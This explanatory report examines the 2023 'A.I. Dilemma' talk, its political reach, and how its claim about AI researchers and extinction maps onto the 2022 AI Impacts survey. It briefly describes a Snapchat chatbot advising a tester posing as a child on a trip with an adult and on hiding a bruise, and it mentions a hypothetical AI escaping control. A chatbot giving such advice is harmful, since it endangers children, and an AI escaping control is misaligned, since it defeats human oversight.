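# The 2023 "A.I. Dilemma" talk and its statistic on AI researchers and human extinction

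## The talk, its speakers and the statistic

"The A.I. Dilemma" is a talk on the risks of artificial intelligence by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two critics of the technology industry. They gave several versions of it, starting in March 2023. About five minutes in, Harris said that half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10 percent chance that humans will go extinct because they fail to control AI. He took the figure from one question in a 2022 survey. Critics soon objected that very few people had answered the question and that the speakers had made too much of the answers.

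### The speakers and the Center for Humane Technology

Harris worked at Google as a design ethicist. In 2013 he circulated a slide deck there urging colleagues to respect their users' attention, and he left at the end of 2015. Raskin was head of user experience at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, according to his biography at DWeb Camp (2023). He also co-founded the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to try to decode animal communication, so he doesn't oppose the technology as such.

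In 2018 the two men and Randima Fernando founded the Center for Humane Technology, a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns for technology designed around people's interests. For its first five years it campaigned mostly about social media. Summit's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) lists Harris as the center's executive director, and The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026) describes him as its president.

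They became widely known through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary in which Harris and other former technology employees explain how social media companies profit from holding people's attention. About 38 million households watched it in its first month. The title of the 2023 talk plays on the film's, and journalists made the connection too. When Lester Holt interviewed the pair for NBC in *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, he introduced them by referring to the documentary. Throughout the talk, they relied on their record of having warned about social media.

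### From private briefings to YouTube

Harris said in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, an April 2026 episode of the podcast Making Sense, that he and Raskin interviewed about a hundred leading people in AI in January 2023, turned what they heard into the talk and took it to New York, Washington and San Francisco. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, a later account of the talk's origins, industry insiders approached the organisation in the spring of 2023. January fits better, since the presentation was ready by early March.

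The New York session drew over a hundred invited leaders from media, government, philanthropy and business, according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023), a hostile account. It took place by 24 March 2023, when the Center for Humane Technology wrote in *The AI Dilemma* (2023) that it had already presented the slides in all three cities. The Daily Beast also reports that Steven Levy of *Wired*, who was in the New York audience, published a scathing article in March. Yet it places the session a month after the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, which would wrongly put it in April. The session may have come before the one in San Francisco, since both Harris and the Center list New York first.

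The San Francisco session took place on 9 March 2023, before OpenAI launched GPT-4. The Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) describes a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers who could influence the future of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the speakers.

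The Center released the talk on 24 March as episode 65 of its podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, and uploaded the San Francisco video to YouTube on 5 April. Harris and Raskin gave the talk again in May at Summit at Sea. DWeb Camp, a June gathering in California, also listed it, and the 2023 Aspen Ideas Festival had a session called *The A.I. Dilemma*.

### The argument, in order

At the start of the San Francisco talk, Raskin said that neither he nor Harris denied the benefits of AI, and that he had built himself a Spanish tutor with ChatGPT in fifteen minutes. They objected to how companies were releasing AI. Harris then asked the audience to imagine that it was 1944 and Robert Oppenheimer was phoning them from inside something called the Manhattan Project. In this scenario, Oppenheimer says that the world is about to change and that the people in charge are going about it dangerously,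 and he asks for help from the outside. He represented the many worried people in the industry who had contacted Harris and Raskin.

Harris then gave the statistic twice in a row and, as a comparison, asked whether the audience would board a plane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10 percent chance of everybody going down with it.

Raskin then gave three rules of technology. The first is that a new technology creates new responsibilities, as when mass-produced cameras led to the need for a legal right to privacy. The second is that a technology that confers power starts a race, and the third is that the race ends in tragedy if nobody coordinates it.

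The speakers applied these rules to social media, which they called humanity's "first contact" with AI. Harris said that a feed that picks the next video is a fairly simple AI whose makers only wanted to maximise engagement, but he blamed it for addiction, polarisation, fake news and a breakdown of democracy. The speakers argued that humanity lost this encounter, and that by the time people understood the harm, politics, journalism and childhood were entangled with the platforms, which had become very hard to regulate.

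Harris and Raskin spent most of their hour on the "second contact", generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. They explained that a design from 2017, the transformer, lets a program treat almost anything as a language, including images, brain scans and wifi signals, so progress in one field carries over to the others. Most of their examples were about what people could do with such systems. A fraudster could copy a voice from three seconds of audio. A chatbot had written working code to exploit a flaw in an email server. Raskin predicted that 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning that whoever had the most computing power would win.

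Some of this material is closer to the fear behind the statistic. The speakers described larger models gaining abilities that nobody had predicted, models generating their own training data, and training methods that correct behaviour in the short term. They said there was no known way to make those corrections last. Raskin also described what he called the "AGI apocalypse", in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system becomes smarter than humans across the board, improves itself and carries out a badly phrased wish with fatal results. He called this a real concern but said the speakers weren't there to talk about it.

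The speakers then turned to the race to deploy AI. Harris said that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. Microsoft was building its chatbot into the Windows taskbar, and Snapchat had put one at the top of its users' lists of friends. Raskin showed an exchange with Snapchat's chatbot in which he posed as a 13-year-old about to go away with a man 18 years older. The chatbot wished the child a memorable birthday and suggested candles.

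The speakers ended with fairly modest requests. They wanted companies to slow the public release of large language models while research continued, and to bear the burden of showing that their systems are safe, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. They also passed on proposals to check the identity of anyone who gets access to a new model and to hold companies liable if their models leak. They answered the worry that a slower America would lose to China by saying that Chinese developers advance by copying what American companies release.

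More broadly, Harris and Raskin hoped institutions would catch up with the technology. After 1945, countries founded the United Nations and later signed test-ban treaties. Harris recalled *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. A panel of officials and thinkers debated it on air immediately afterwards. Raskin wanted a similar televised discussion between the heads of the AI companies, safety experts and civic groups.

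### Where the statistic stands, and what it is for

Very little of the talk is about extinction. The Center for Humane Technology gives the video's length as one hour and seven minutes. According to a viewer's list of chapter times under the YouTube upload, the Center's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the statistic and the plane take up 47 seconds, from 4:49 to 5:36. Harris returned to both for about a minute at around the fiftieth minute. Upcarta's fact-check, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, overstates the figure's role in the talk by calling it Harris's "main argument". The impression is understandable, because the Center put the 10 percent claim first among the takeaways on its podcast page, and the edited video, Harris and Raskin's *The Ai Dilemma*, opens with a clip of it before Wozniak speaks.

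Harris used the statistic both times to show the audience how high the stakes were, on the authority of the people who build the technology. In the opening, he compared AI to the atomic bomb, asked why anyone would say such a thing, and offered the survey as the answer. Near the end, he used it to counter the comforting thought that the cleverest people in AI safety must know a way to do this safely. The survey also allowed him to speak of AI researchers in general. The interviews were weak evidence about the profession, because they were a hundred private conversations with people who were worried enough to talk.

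Most of the talk, including its points about cloned voices and Snapchat's chatbot, would stand even if the statistic were worthless. It would lose the plane analogy and the suggestion that the experts themselves expect a real chance of the worst outcome. The statistic also fits poorly with the rest of the argument. Harris quoted a probability of extinction through loss of control, roughly the scenario Raskin set aside a few minutes later. The remedy they proposed, slower public release, would do little about a system that escaped control inside a laboratory.

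Later in the talk, Raskin said that even experts are poor at predicting AI. His example was a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters expected AI to reach 52 percent on competition mathematics in four years, but it took less than one. He could fairly answer that these forecasters erred by expecting too little, but his claim still gives the audience some reason to question the expert prediction it heard at the start.

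### The survey, and how to read its figure

The figure comes from the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran among authors at two machine-learning conferences. According to The Daily Beast, AI Impacts contacted 4,271 people, and about 150 answered the question Harris relied on.

Three statistical terms recur in the dispute and can be explained with an invented survey. Suppose someone asks 50 researchers for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, and ten reply. Their answers, from lowest to highest, are 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent.

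The **median** is the middle answer when the answers are in order. With ten answers, the fifth and sixth are in the middle. Both are 10 here, so the median is 10 percent. At least half of the answers are always equal to the median or higher, so it is correct to report such a result as "half of the respondents said 10 percent or more" (here, six of the ten did). The median doesn't show how far apart the answers are. If the 50 were 99, the median would still be 10. It also doesn't mean that the group agrees on 10 percent, since four of these ten people said 5 percent or less.

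The **response rate** is the share of the people invited who answered, here ten out of 50, or 20 percent. A low rate does not by itself make the result wrong. If the 40 researchers who did not reply hold the same spread of views as the ten who did, the median for all 50 is still 10 percent.

**Non-response bias** is the error that arises when the people who don't answer a survey would have answered differently from those who do. If all 40 non-respondents would have said 1 percent, and ignored the invitation because they found the question foolish, the median for the whole group of 50 would be 1 percent and the survey's median would be ten times too high. If they would all have said 20 percent but were too busy to reply, the true median would be 20 percent and the survey's would be too low. Determining which of these happened requires some information about the non-respondents, not just the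 ten answers.

The 10 percent claim could be false, distorted, or accurate but missing context, and critics tend to conflate these charges. The fact-check calls it false, which would require showing that the survey produced no such result. The claim would be distorted if the result exists but Harris and Raskin changed the question's meaning or presented the views of a few respondents as those of a whole field. It would be missing context if it is accurate but omits information a listener needs to judge it, such as the number of people who answered. The critics' own figures also need checking. The Daily Beast reports that 3 percent of the people contacted answered the question, while Upcarta gives a response rate of 4 percent.

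## How far the talk reached, and what policymakers did with it

A claim is worth checking if many people heard it or if someone with power relied on it. Audience figures show how many people could have heard the talk. Records of meetings show that Harris and Raskin had access to officials, but seldom what the officials took from the meetings. An official document that cites the speakers is better evidence than either, because it shows how someone in government used their material.

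The 10 percent claim is worth checking mainly because of its audience. The video got millions of views, and the speakers reached senators, the White House and at least one governor. But the senator who cited Harris in an official letter was writing about Snapchat's chatbot, and the senator who caused a public row did so with a claim about chemistry, apparently taken from the talk.

### The audience

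The Center for Humane Technology puts the talk's reach at 3.6 million views. The figure comes from an undated page that ends with a request for donations, but YouTube's counter supports it, showing 3,390,320 views for the Center's upload in April 2024. Nearly half the views came in the first 36 days after the upload. The video had passed 1.6 million views by 11 May 2023, according to *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023), an episode of the Center's podcast.

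In that episode the Center spoke of 1.6 million people, which isn't the same as 1.6 million views. Someone who watches twice can count twice, and many viewers leave an hour-long video well before the end. The edited video opens with a clip of the statistic, so a person who left after a minute would have heard the 10 percent claim and almost nothing else. But the view count leaves out podcast listeners, and it records a group watching together, such as a class of thirty, as one view. One commenter under the video wrote of showing it to middle school classes, and another had found material in it for a corporate board.

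This is a big audience for an hour-long lecture, though less than a tenth of what the documentary *The Social Dilemma* drew in its first month. The Center calls the talk one of the most watched presentations on AI risks, which is plausible, but it lists no others for comparison. It also credits the talk with bringing the idea of an "AI race" into mainstream conversation and with spurring on the safety teams inside AI companies, but it gives no evidence for either claim. The first is doubtful, since people had been writing about an AI race between America and China for years.

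### Meetings with officials

The Center for Humane Technology says the talk informed policy discussions, including "briefings to governors and their offices". This is the weakest evidence of contact with policymakers, because the Center names no governor, state or date, and the phrase could also describe a call with a governor's staff. The claim may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

The evidence for the White House is better, though it comes from the press and not from an official record. According to a profile of Bruce Reed, then deputy chief of staff, Tristan Harris and colleagues had a meeting there in spring 2023. President Biden issued his executive order on AI that October, but the timing alone doesn't show that the meeting influenced it.

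But the order had many other sources. Fortune (2023) reported that months of meetings came before the drafting. Biden's science advisory council discussed AI at two meetings, his Cabinet discussed it at two more, and the president questioned technology executives and civil society advocates at several gatherings. Reed said in an interview that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone".

Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, starts the story instead in March 2023, when Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, demonstrated AI to Biden on a laptop in the Oval Office. Levy says this happened because ChatGPT had stunned the world. He had attended the New York session of the talk and disliked it, so he was unlikely to give Harris much credit, but ChatGPT is still the simpler explanation.

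Reed, a senior official, met with Harris while the White House was deciding what to do about AI. Showing that Harris changed the order would require tracing one of its provisions back to their conversation. The fact that they met also doesn't establish that the 10 percent claim came up.

Harris also attended a closed Senate meeting on AI in September 2023, six months after the talk. It was one of nine that Senator Chuck Schumer was planning as a "crash course" for his colleagues, according to George Washington University's *What Washington should be doing to tackle AI risks* (2023), and the guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Harris had been criticising companies that these guests ran. Congress was already paying attention to AI before the talk, however. Anna Lenhart, a former House staffer who had worked on technology policy for years, complained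 that Congress had been talking about AI's harms "forever".

It is also hard to credit the talk with these invitations. When Steve Wozniak introduced Harris and Raskin in San Francisco, he said they had already advised heads of state, members of Congress and national security leaders. Officials may have wanted to hear from Harris because of *The Social Dilemma* and his years of work on social media, and might have invited him even without the talk.

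### Bennet's letter

On 21 March 2023 Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado sent an official letter about chatbots and children to the heads of OpenAI, Snap, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Bennet (2023) named Harris as a source, citing his tweet with the results of Raskin's test of Snapchat's chatbot. Harris had posted it on 10 March, the day after the San Francisco talk.

Bennet used two parts of the test. In one, the chatbot explained how a child could cover up a bruise before a visit from child protection officers. In the other, the tester posed as a 13-year-old girl, and the chatbot suggested ways to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. It also gave the advice about candles that Raskin had shown his audience. The ages match those in the talk. Bennet attributed the test to "researchers", but it was Raskin who had signed up for an account.

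The letter asked the companies to answer five sets of questions by 28 April. It didn't oblige them to do anything, though such a letter can embarrass a company. Bennet wanted to know what safety features they had for younger users, whether they assessed harms to children before releasing a product, how they audited their models, what they did with the data younger users typed in, and how many staff worked on safety.

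Harris's material clearly reached a senator's office within eleven days and later reached five chief executives, but how much difference it made is less clear. Bennet might well have written the letter without Harris. He also cited a *Washington Post* reporter who had posed as a 15-year-old boy and got similarly bad advice from the same chatbot, and he listed several alarming conversations with Microsoft's Bing. Like Harris and Raskin, he warned of a "race" to deploy generative AI, but by then that was a common way to describe the competition between the companies.

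Bennet did not cite the talk itself or mention extinction in his letter. The letter is good evidence that Harris could influence lawmakers on child safety, but it is no evidence that the 10 percent claim influenced anyone.

### Murphy's tweet about chemistry

On the evening of 26 March 2023, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut told his more than one million Twitter followers that "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry." He wrote that nobody had built this into the model or programmed it to learn the subject, and that it had "decided to teach itself" and then shared what it knew with anyone who asked. He warned that something was coming and that "we aren't ready."

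A source "with close knowledge of the situation" traced the tweet to a presentation by Harris and Raskin, according to The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom*. This is the account of one anonymous source, but the tweet's wording supports it. In San Francisco, Harris had said that the new models "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", and that anyone who wanted to make nerve gas with supplies from Home Depot could now get help, because "we just shipped that ability to over 100 million people". Raskin added that "we didn't know", and that people had discovered the ability only after the release. Murphy made the same points in much the same order, but didn't mention nerve gas.

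Murphy can't have got them from the YouTube video, which went up ten days after his tweet. That leaves the podcast, released on 24 March, and the private sessions, including one held in Washington by that date. The Washington session is more likely, because it was meant for people like him and the anonymous source spoke of a presentation. But he could have listened to the podcast that weekend. If he attended the Washington session, he may have heard slightly different wording from that in the San Francisco transcript.

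The part of the tweet in which ChatGPT "decided" to study chemistry seems to be Murphy's own. Harris and Raskin called the models "Gollems", after the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life, but Harris told the San Francisco audience that he did not mean the models had minds or goals of their own. Murphy left out that caveat. The speakers share the blame, though, because it is hard to hear that a machine "silently taught itself" something without imagining that it meant to.

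AI researchers objected within hours. Grady Booch, a well-known software engineer, replied that the claim was "simply not true". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Murphy that "every sentence is incorrect", and Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, asked him to stop spreading misinformation.

Mitchell objected that the chatbot doesn't decide anything. People train the program to predict the next piece of text, using vast amounts of writing, much of it about chemistry. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a similar point about the last part of the claim, telling Gizmodo (2023) that ChatGPT answers questions from the public because OpenAI gave it an interface for doing so. On this view, Murphy had attributed OpenAI's decisions to its product, even though he wanted to regulate the company.

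Others worried about the effect on policy. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, said that this kind of hype distracts from AI's dependence on a handful of firms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, told VentureBeat that there was an organised campaign of disinformation. He also complained of a "show-and-tell in D.C. and San Francisco" with deepfakes, which sounds very much like the talk. He thought such efforts drew attention away from harms such as Black Americans being audited for tax at three times the rate of white Americans.

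He did not accuse Murphy of taking part, and he admitted he didn't know who was behind the campaign. He offered no evidence that anyone meant to deceive. Two worried men presenting the same slides in different cities would explain what he saw just as well.

### What the chemistry research found

The research behind the claim is a preprint, a paper posted before other scientists have reviewed it. The Center listed it under the YouTube video as *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?* The researchers tested whether a general language model could compete with machine-learning programs designed for chemistry. They asked GPT-3, an older model than the one in ChatGPT, about the properties of molecules and materials and the yields of chemical reactions. It did about as well as the specialised programs and sometimes better, particularly when there were few examples to learn from.

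Harris had a real finding to report. A general model had matched or beaten systems designed for the job, which surprised the researchers too. But GPT-3 had not taught itself, and Harris's description was close to the opposite of what happened. In the published version, *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*, the researchers explain that they fine-tuned the model, giving it further training on chemical questions with the correct answers.

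Harris also applied the result to ChatGPT, telling the audience that they could try this for themselves by playing with it "right now". The ordinary chatbot had not had the extra training, and it was bad at much easier chemistry. In one set of tests, GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, got 10 percent of salt problems right and none of the titration problems. Predicting the yield of a reaction is also very different from guiding an amateur through the production of nerve gas.

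Raskin's "we didn't know" is partly wrong as well. According to the University of Rochester's *Large language models could be the catalyst for a new era* (2023), the chemical engineer Andrew White had been using early versions of GPT-4 since September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. He was a member of OpenAI's "red team", a group the company hired to look for risks. OpenAI evidently thought a chemist should examine GPT-4, but this doesn't show that anyone had examined the model behind ChatGPT before its release.

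The speakers' general point was better supported. OpenAI trained these models to predict text, and their skill in any one subject is largely a by-product that developers discover by testing. Researchers call an ability "emergent" when larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Raskin's examples were that models suddenly became able to do arithmetic as they grew, and that a model trained to answer questions only in English could also answer them in Persian. Harris quoted Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, as saying there were dozens of such cases and few compelling explanations for them.

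In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, Mitchell agrees that there is a lot about these systems that scientists don't understand, but adds that they also understand a good deal. The speakers could have made their argument using arithmetic as the example instead of chemistry.

Read this way, Murphy's tweet was slightly less wrong than his critics said. "Decided" is false, and "taught itself" is badly misleading. Whether chemistry was "built into the model" depends on what the phrase means, because OpenAI supplied the training text but no rules of chemistry. His claim that nobody programmed the model to learn complicated chemistry is roughly true.

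Some of the corrections were also careless. The Daily Beast compared ChatGPT to the predictive text on a phone and said it ran on "GPT-3.4", a model that doesn't exist. According to Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can't Decide to Do Anything*, a note that Twitter users attached to the tweet described ChatGPT as "a system of averages", which also explains little.

Harris and Raskin didn't invent the chemistry result, and they told viewers where to find it, but the paper did not support what they said about it. That is a useful warning for anyone checking the 10 percent claim, because the 2022 survey behind it comes first in the same list of sources.

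### Murphy's reply

Murphy answered that it was "easy and fun to terminology shame policymakers on tech". He was sure of his premise that handing so many human functions over to AI could be disastrous and that the country wasn't having a proper conversation about it. In further tweets, which Mitchell quotes, he said that of course he knew AI doesn't learn as a human does and had been using shorthand. He accused his critics of trying to bully politicians out of regulating new technology.

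The accusation made little sense to Mitchell, because many of the critics, herself included, wanted more transparency and accountability from the companies. She did regret her tone. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, was kinder. She told Gizmodo that she saw a lawmaker "learning in public" and that there was nothing wrong with making mistakes along the way.

Murphy also wrote that he was not talking about "AI going rogue and destroying humanity". If he saw the whole presentation, he heard the 10 percent claim and the plane analogy near the beginning. But he came away alarmed about something else, and the statistic seems to have made little impression on him. He is the clearest known case of a lawmaker reacting publicly to the talk, though one senator's reaction doesn't prove much.

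In a June 2025 essay, he accused the leading AI companies of a "fraud" on the American people and of racing to release "job-killing AGI" (Perrigo, 2025, in *TIME100 AI 2025*). His description of companies racing one another resembles the talk's, but his argument is about mass job loss and social upheaval, and he could have reached it without the talk.

### The 2026 film

Three years after the talk, Harris and Raskin appeared in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Charlie Tyrell and Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*. Roher was about to become a father and asked many of his interviewees whether this was a good time to have a child, including the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. KVCR News' *Expert talks about the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence* (2026)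 played a clip in which Roher asks Harris whether he would want to start a family, and Harris says only "I..." in reply.

Raskin said in a conversation with the film's team for the Center for Humane Technology that he and Harris had wanted "a Day After for AI" ever since "The A.I. Dilemma", referring to the nuclear war film Harris had described on stage. In April 2026, Harris said in the Making Sense interview transcribed by The Singju Post that the talk and the film both counter the myth that nobody can know where AI is heading. The film comes closer than anything before it to the televised discussion Raskin had asked for in 2023, although the company heads give interviews and do not debate their critics.

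After a screening at Dartmouth College on 28 May 2026, a panel of professors agreed that the film amplified the hype and anxiety that help AI companies win investment and contracts, according to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices*. West and Bender had made the same complaint about Murphy's tweet. The professors wanted more about present harms. Panelist Susan Brison asked about growing wealth inequality, which the AI race was making worse.

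The film also gave Harris and Raskin a reason to go on *This is Gavin Newsom*, the California governor's podcast. In the episode "Can Artificial Intelligence Be Controlled?", the three talked for about seven minutes about regulating AI and later for about eleven about what California should do. The episode is much better evidence than the Center's mention of unnamed governors, because anyone can listen to it. It shows that the governor of the state where several of the largest AI companies are based took the two men seriously enough to discuss policy with them in public, but not that he signed or vetoed a bill because of anything they told him.

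## Matching the quoted statistic to the survey question behind it

Within a few weeks, Harris gave one version of the 10 percent claim on stage, NBC broadcast another, and Harris and Raskin put a third in a newspaper essay. AI Impacts had asked three separate questions about the worst outcomes of AI and got different answers, so changing a few words can make an accurate quotation inaccurate, even if it still looks like a paraphrase of the same finding.

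Harris's sentence in the talk correctly reports the numbers from the control question, and NBC's correctly reports the result of the long-run outcome question. The essay gives the number from the control question, but its description is closer to the general extinction question, where the median was half as high.

### How people worded the claim

In San Francisco, Harris said that half of AI researchers believe there is a "10% or greater chance that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI", according to a transcript of the Center for Humane Technology's video. He then repeated the claim in a shorter form that didn't mention extinction, though the meaning was clear from context. When he introduced the figure, he said it had surprised him but didn't say who had collected it.

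The claim also led the takeaways on the podcast page, but the Center for Humane Technology's later page about the talk leaves it out.

Harris also used the statistic to promote the talk on Twitter, in a thread with a picture of a crashed airplane. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt critique, *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, quotes him as writing that "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES".

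NBC worded the statistic differently. In *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, Lester Holt said Raskin had pointed to a recent survey of AI researchers in which nearly half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI could eventually result in "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". Raskin then used a figure of 50 percent in the airplane comparison, so viewers heard both "nearly half" and "half" within a minute.

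In the *New York Times* essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, published on 24 March 2023, Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari described a survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". They wrote that half of those surveyed gave a chance of 10 percent or more to "human extinction (or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment) from future A.I. systems".

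A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark used the figure in a *Time* article, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). He asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity. He then wrote that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. Later in the article, he referred to "half of all AI researchers".

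The claim also reached websites that rarely cover AI research. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers* quoted Harris's sentence in full, but the editors left the 10 percent figure out of the headline and wrote that half of researchers believe AI "could cause humans to go extinct". The article also mentioned that 36 percent of AI scientists feared a "nuclear-level catastrophe", a figure that doesn't come from the 2022 survey.

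| Version | Who believes it | Share | Probability | Outcome | Cause | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris in the talk | AI researchers | Half | 10 percent or more | Human extinction | Human inability to control AI | None spoken at that point; the survey is listed under the video |
| Holt on NBC | AI researchers in a survey | Nearly half | 10 percent or more | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | AI | "A recent survey", not named |
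| Harari and colleagues | Those surveyed, out of over 700 academics and researchers | Half | 10 percent or more | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Future AI systems | A 2022 survey, with a link |
| Tegmark | AI researchers, later "all AI researchers" | Half | 10 percent or more | Human extinction | AI | "A recent survey", with a link |
| BroBible, headline | AI researchers | Half | None | Human extinction | AI | None; the article quotes Harris |

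The outcome and the cause are the best clues to which question a version came from, because they change from row to row while the share and the probability hardly do, except in the headline.

### How AI Impacts ran the survey

The 2022 survey largely repeated one that researchers at AI Impacts had helped to run in 2016. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team started with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and randomly divided them between its own survey and another group's. It then looked for email addresses in their papers, other public data and records from earlier surveys, and wrote to everyone in its share whose address it found.

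The survey was open from 12 June to 3 August 2022, and 738 people answered at least part of it, a response rate of 17 percent. The critics' figures of 3 and 4 percent are much lower because they concern a single question, which AI Impacts asked only some of the respondents.

The exported questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* runs to 42 pages, with items ranging from folding laundry to winning the World Series of Poker. The team expected a typical respondent to need only about 15 minutes, so it gave each new respondent a random selection of questions. People who had taken part in earlier surveys got the questions they had answered before, in a slightly longer survey.

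Katja Grace, who led the survey, later explained in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this arrangement also lets her team test several wordings of one question. Respondents are assigned a wording at random, so the groups should hold similar views, and a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording. With small groups, though, such a difference can also be due to chance.

In the survey's introduction, the team told respondents that many questions involved substantial uncertainties and asked for their "current best guesses". For the relevant questions, respondents typed in their own percentages instead of choosing figures such as 5 or 10 from a list.

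### The three questions and their results

The long-run outcome question is the oldest of the three, and AI Impacts had also asked it in 2016. It defines high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, as the stage at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity.

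| Long-run effect on humanity | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing | 10% | 24% | 27% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% | 14% |
| Extremely bad, e.g. human extinction | 5% | 14% | 9% |

The medians add up to only 60 percent because AI Impacts found the middle answer for each outcome separately, and the person in the middle of one list need not be in the middle of another. The means add up to 100 percent, apart from rounding. For the extremely bad outcome, the mean is almost three times the median because a minority of very high answers raises the mean.

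Respondents disagreed a lot about the extremely bad outcome, whose median probability was 5 percent. AI Impacts reports that 48 percent of them gave it a probability of at least 10 percent and 25 percent gave it zero, which leaves about 27 percent in between. On average, respondents thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, giving the two good outcomes a combined 50 percent and the two bad outcomes 31 percent. None of the versions in the table of wordings includes this comparison.

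The long-run outcome question mentions extinction only as an example of "extremely bad", so a respondent could have been thinking of a world war that humanity survived, or a dictatorship that lasted for centuries. Grace (2022) wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the levels of badness had seemed ambiguous in retrospect, so she added two questions that mentioned extinction explicitly. AI Impacts asked each participant in a subset of the sample one of the two.

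For the general extinction question, AI Impacts asked respondents how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent.

For the control question, AI Impacts kept the outcome the same and changed the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median answer was 10 percent.

Neither of these questions mentions HLMI, asks people to assume that it will exist, or sets a deadline, which makes them harder to compare with the long-run outcome question. For example, someone might think that HLMI has a 50 percent chance of ever existing and that, if it does, the result has a 10 percent chance of being extremely bad. That person would answer 10 percent to the long-run outcome question but could consistently answer 5 percent to the general extinction question.

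Grace found it most interesting that both medians were so high. She took this as a sign that people who had put probability on "extremely bad" in the older question weren't just exaggerating lesser disasters. The median for the general extinction question was also 5 percent, which supports her interpretation. But that question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so its median doesn't show that those people were thinking only of extinction.

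### Which question each version came from

Harris's sentence in the talk is the easiest to match to a survey question, because the control question is the only one that mentions an inability to control AI and the only one with a median of 10 percent.

Harris turned the median reported by AI Impacts into a statement about half of researchers. That step is sound, because a median of 10 percent means at least half of the answers were 10 percent or more. AI Impacts reasons the same way about its own results, noting that a median of 5 percent for the extremely bad outcome means at least half of respondents gave it 5 percent or more.

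The words "or greater" are essential because people who type in a percentage like round numbers, and some of those who answered the control question will have typed exactly 10. "Half said more than 10 percent" could therefore be false. For the same reason, the share who said 10 percent or more is probably a little above half, so Harris's "half" may be slightly too low. He was less accurate in his tweet than in his talk, because he wrote that 50 percent of people give a 10 percent chance, as if half of them had chosen the same number.

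In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt calls the claim false. She objects that the survey's questions use vague terms, that few people answered them and that its organisers and funders already worried about AI. All of this could be true and AI Impacts could still have got the result Harris quoted. She also quotes the talk carelessly, attributing to it the phrases "over 700 top academics and researchers" and "future AI systems". These match the *New York Times* essay, and Harris used neither when he introduced the statistic on stage.

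Holt's version comes from the long-run outcome question. "Nearly half" refers to the 48 percent, "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction" is the last of the five options, and "eventually" is a fair substitute for "in the long run". His sentence is so close to AI Impacts' summary that someone at NBC had probably read it. It leaves out the assumption that HLMI will exist, but is otherwise the most faithful version. Raskin's 50 percent a moment later fits the control question better, although he may just have been rounding.

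The sentence by Harari and colleagues is harder to match to one question because it combines two results. Its phrase about disempowerment appears only in the two extinction questions. The cause it names, "future A.I. systems", covers any way AI might bring about the disaster, as the general extinction question does. But the median answer to that question was 5 percent. At least half of the people who answered it said 5 percent or less, so no more than half can have said 10 percent or more. The figures of half and 10 percent must come from the control question, which the essay doesn't mention.

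The survey question closest to the essay's wording had a median answer of 5 percent, which readers could have found by following the essay's link. AI Impacts put the more specific question, about humanity being destroyed because it can't control AI, to other researchers, whose median was 10 percent. The essay's wording is partly defensible, because anyone who sees a 10 percent chance of that outcome must also see at least a 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity.

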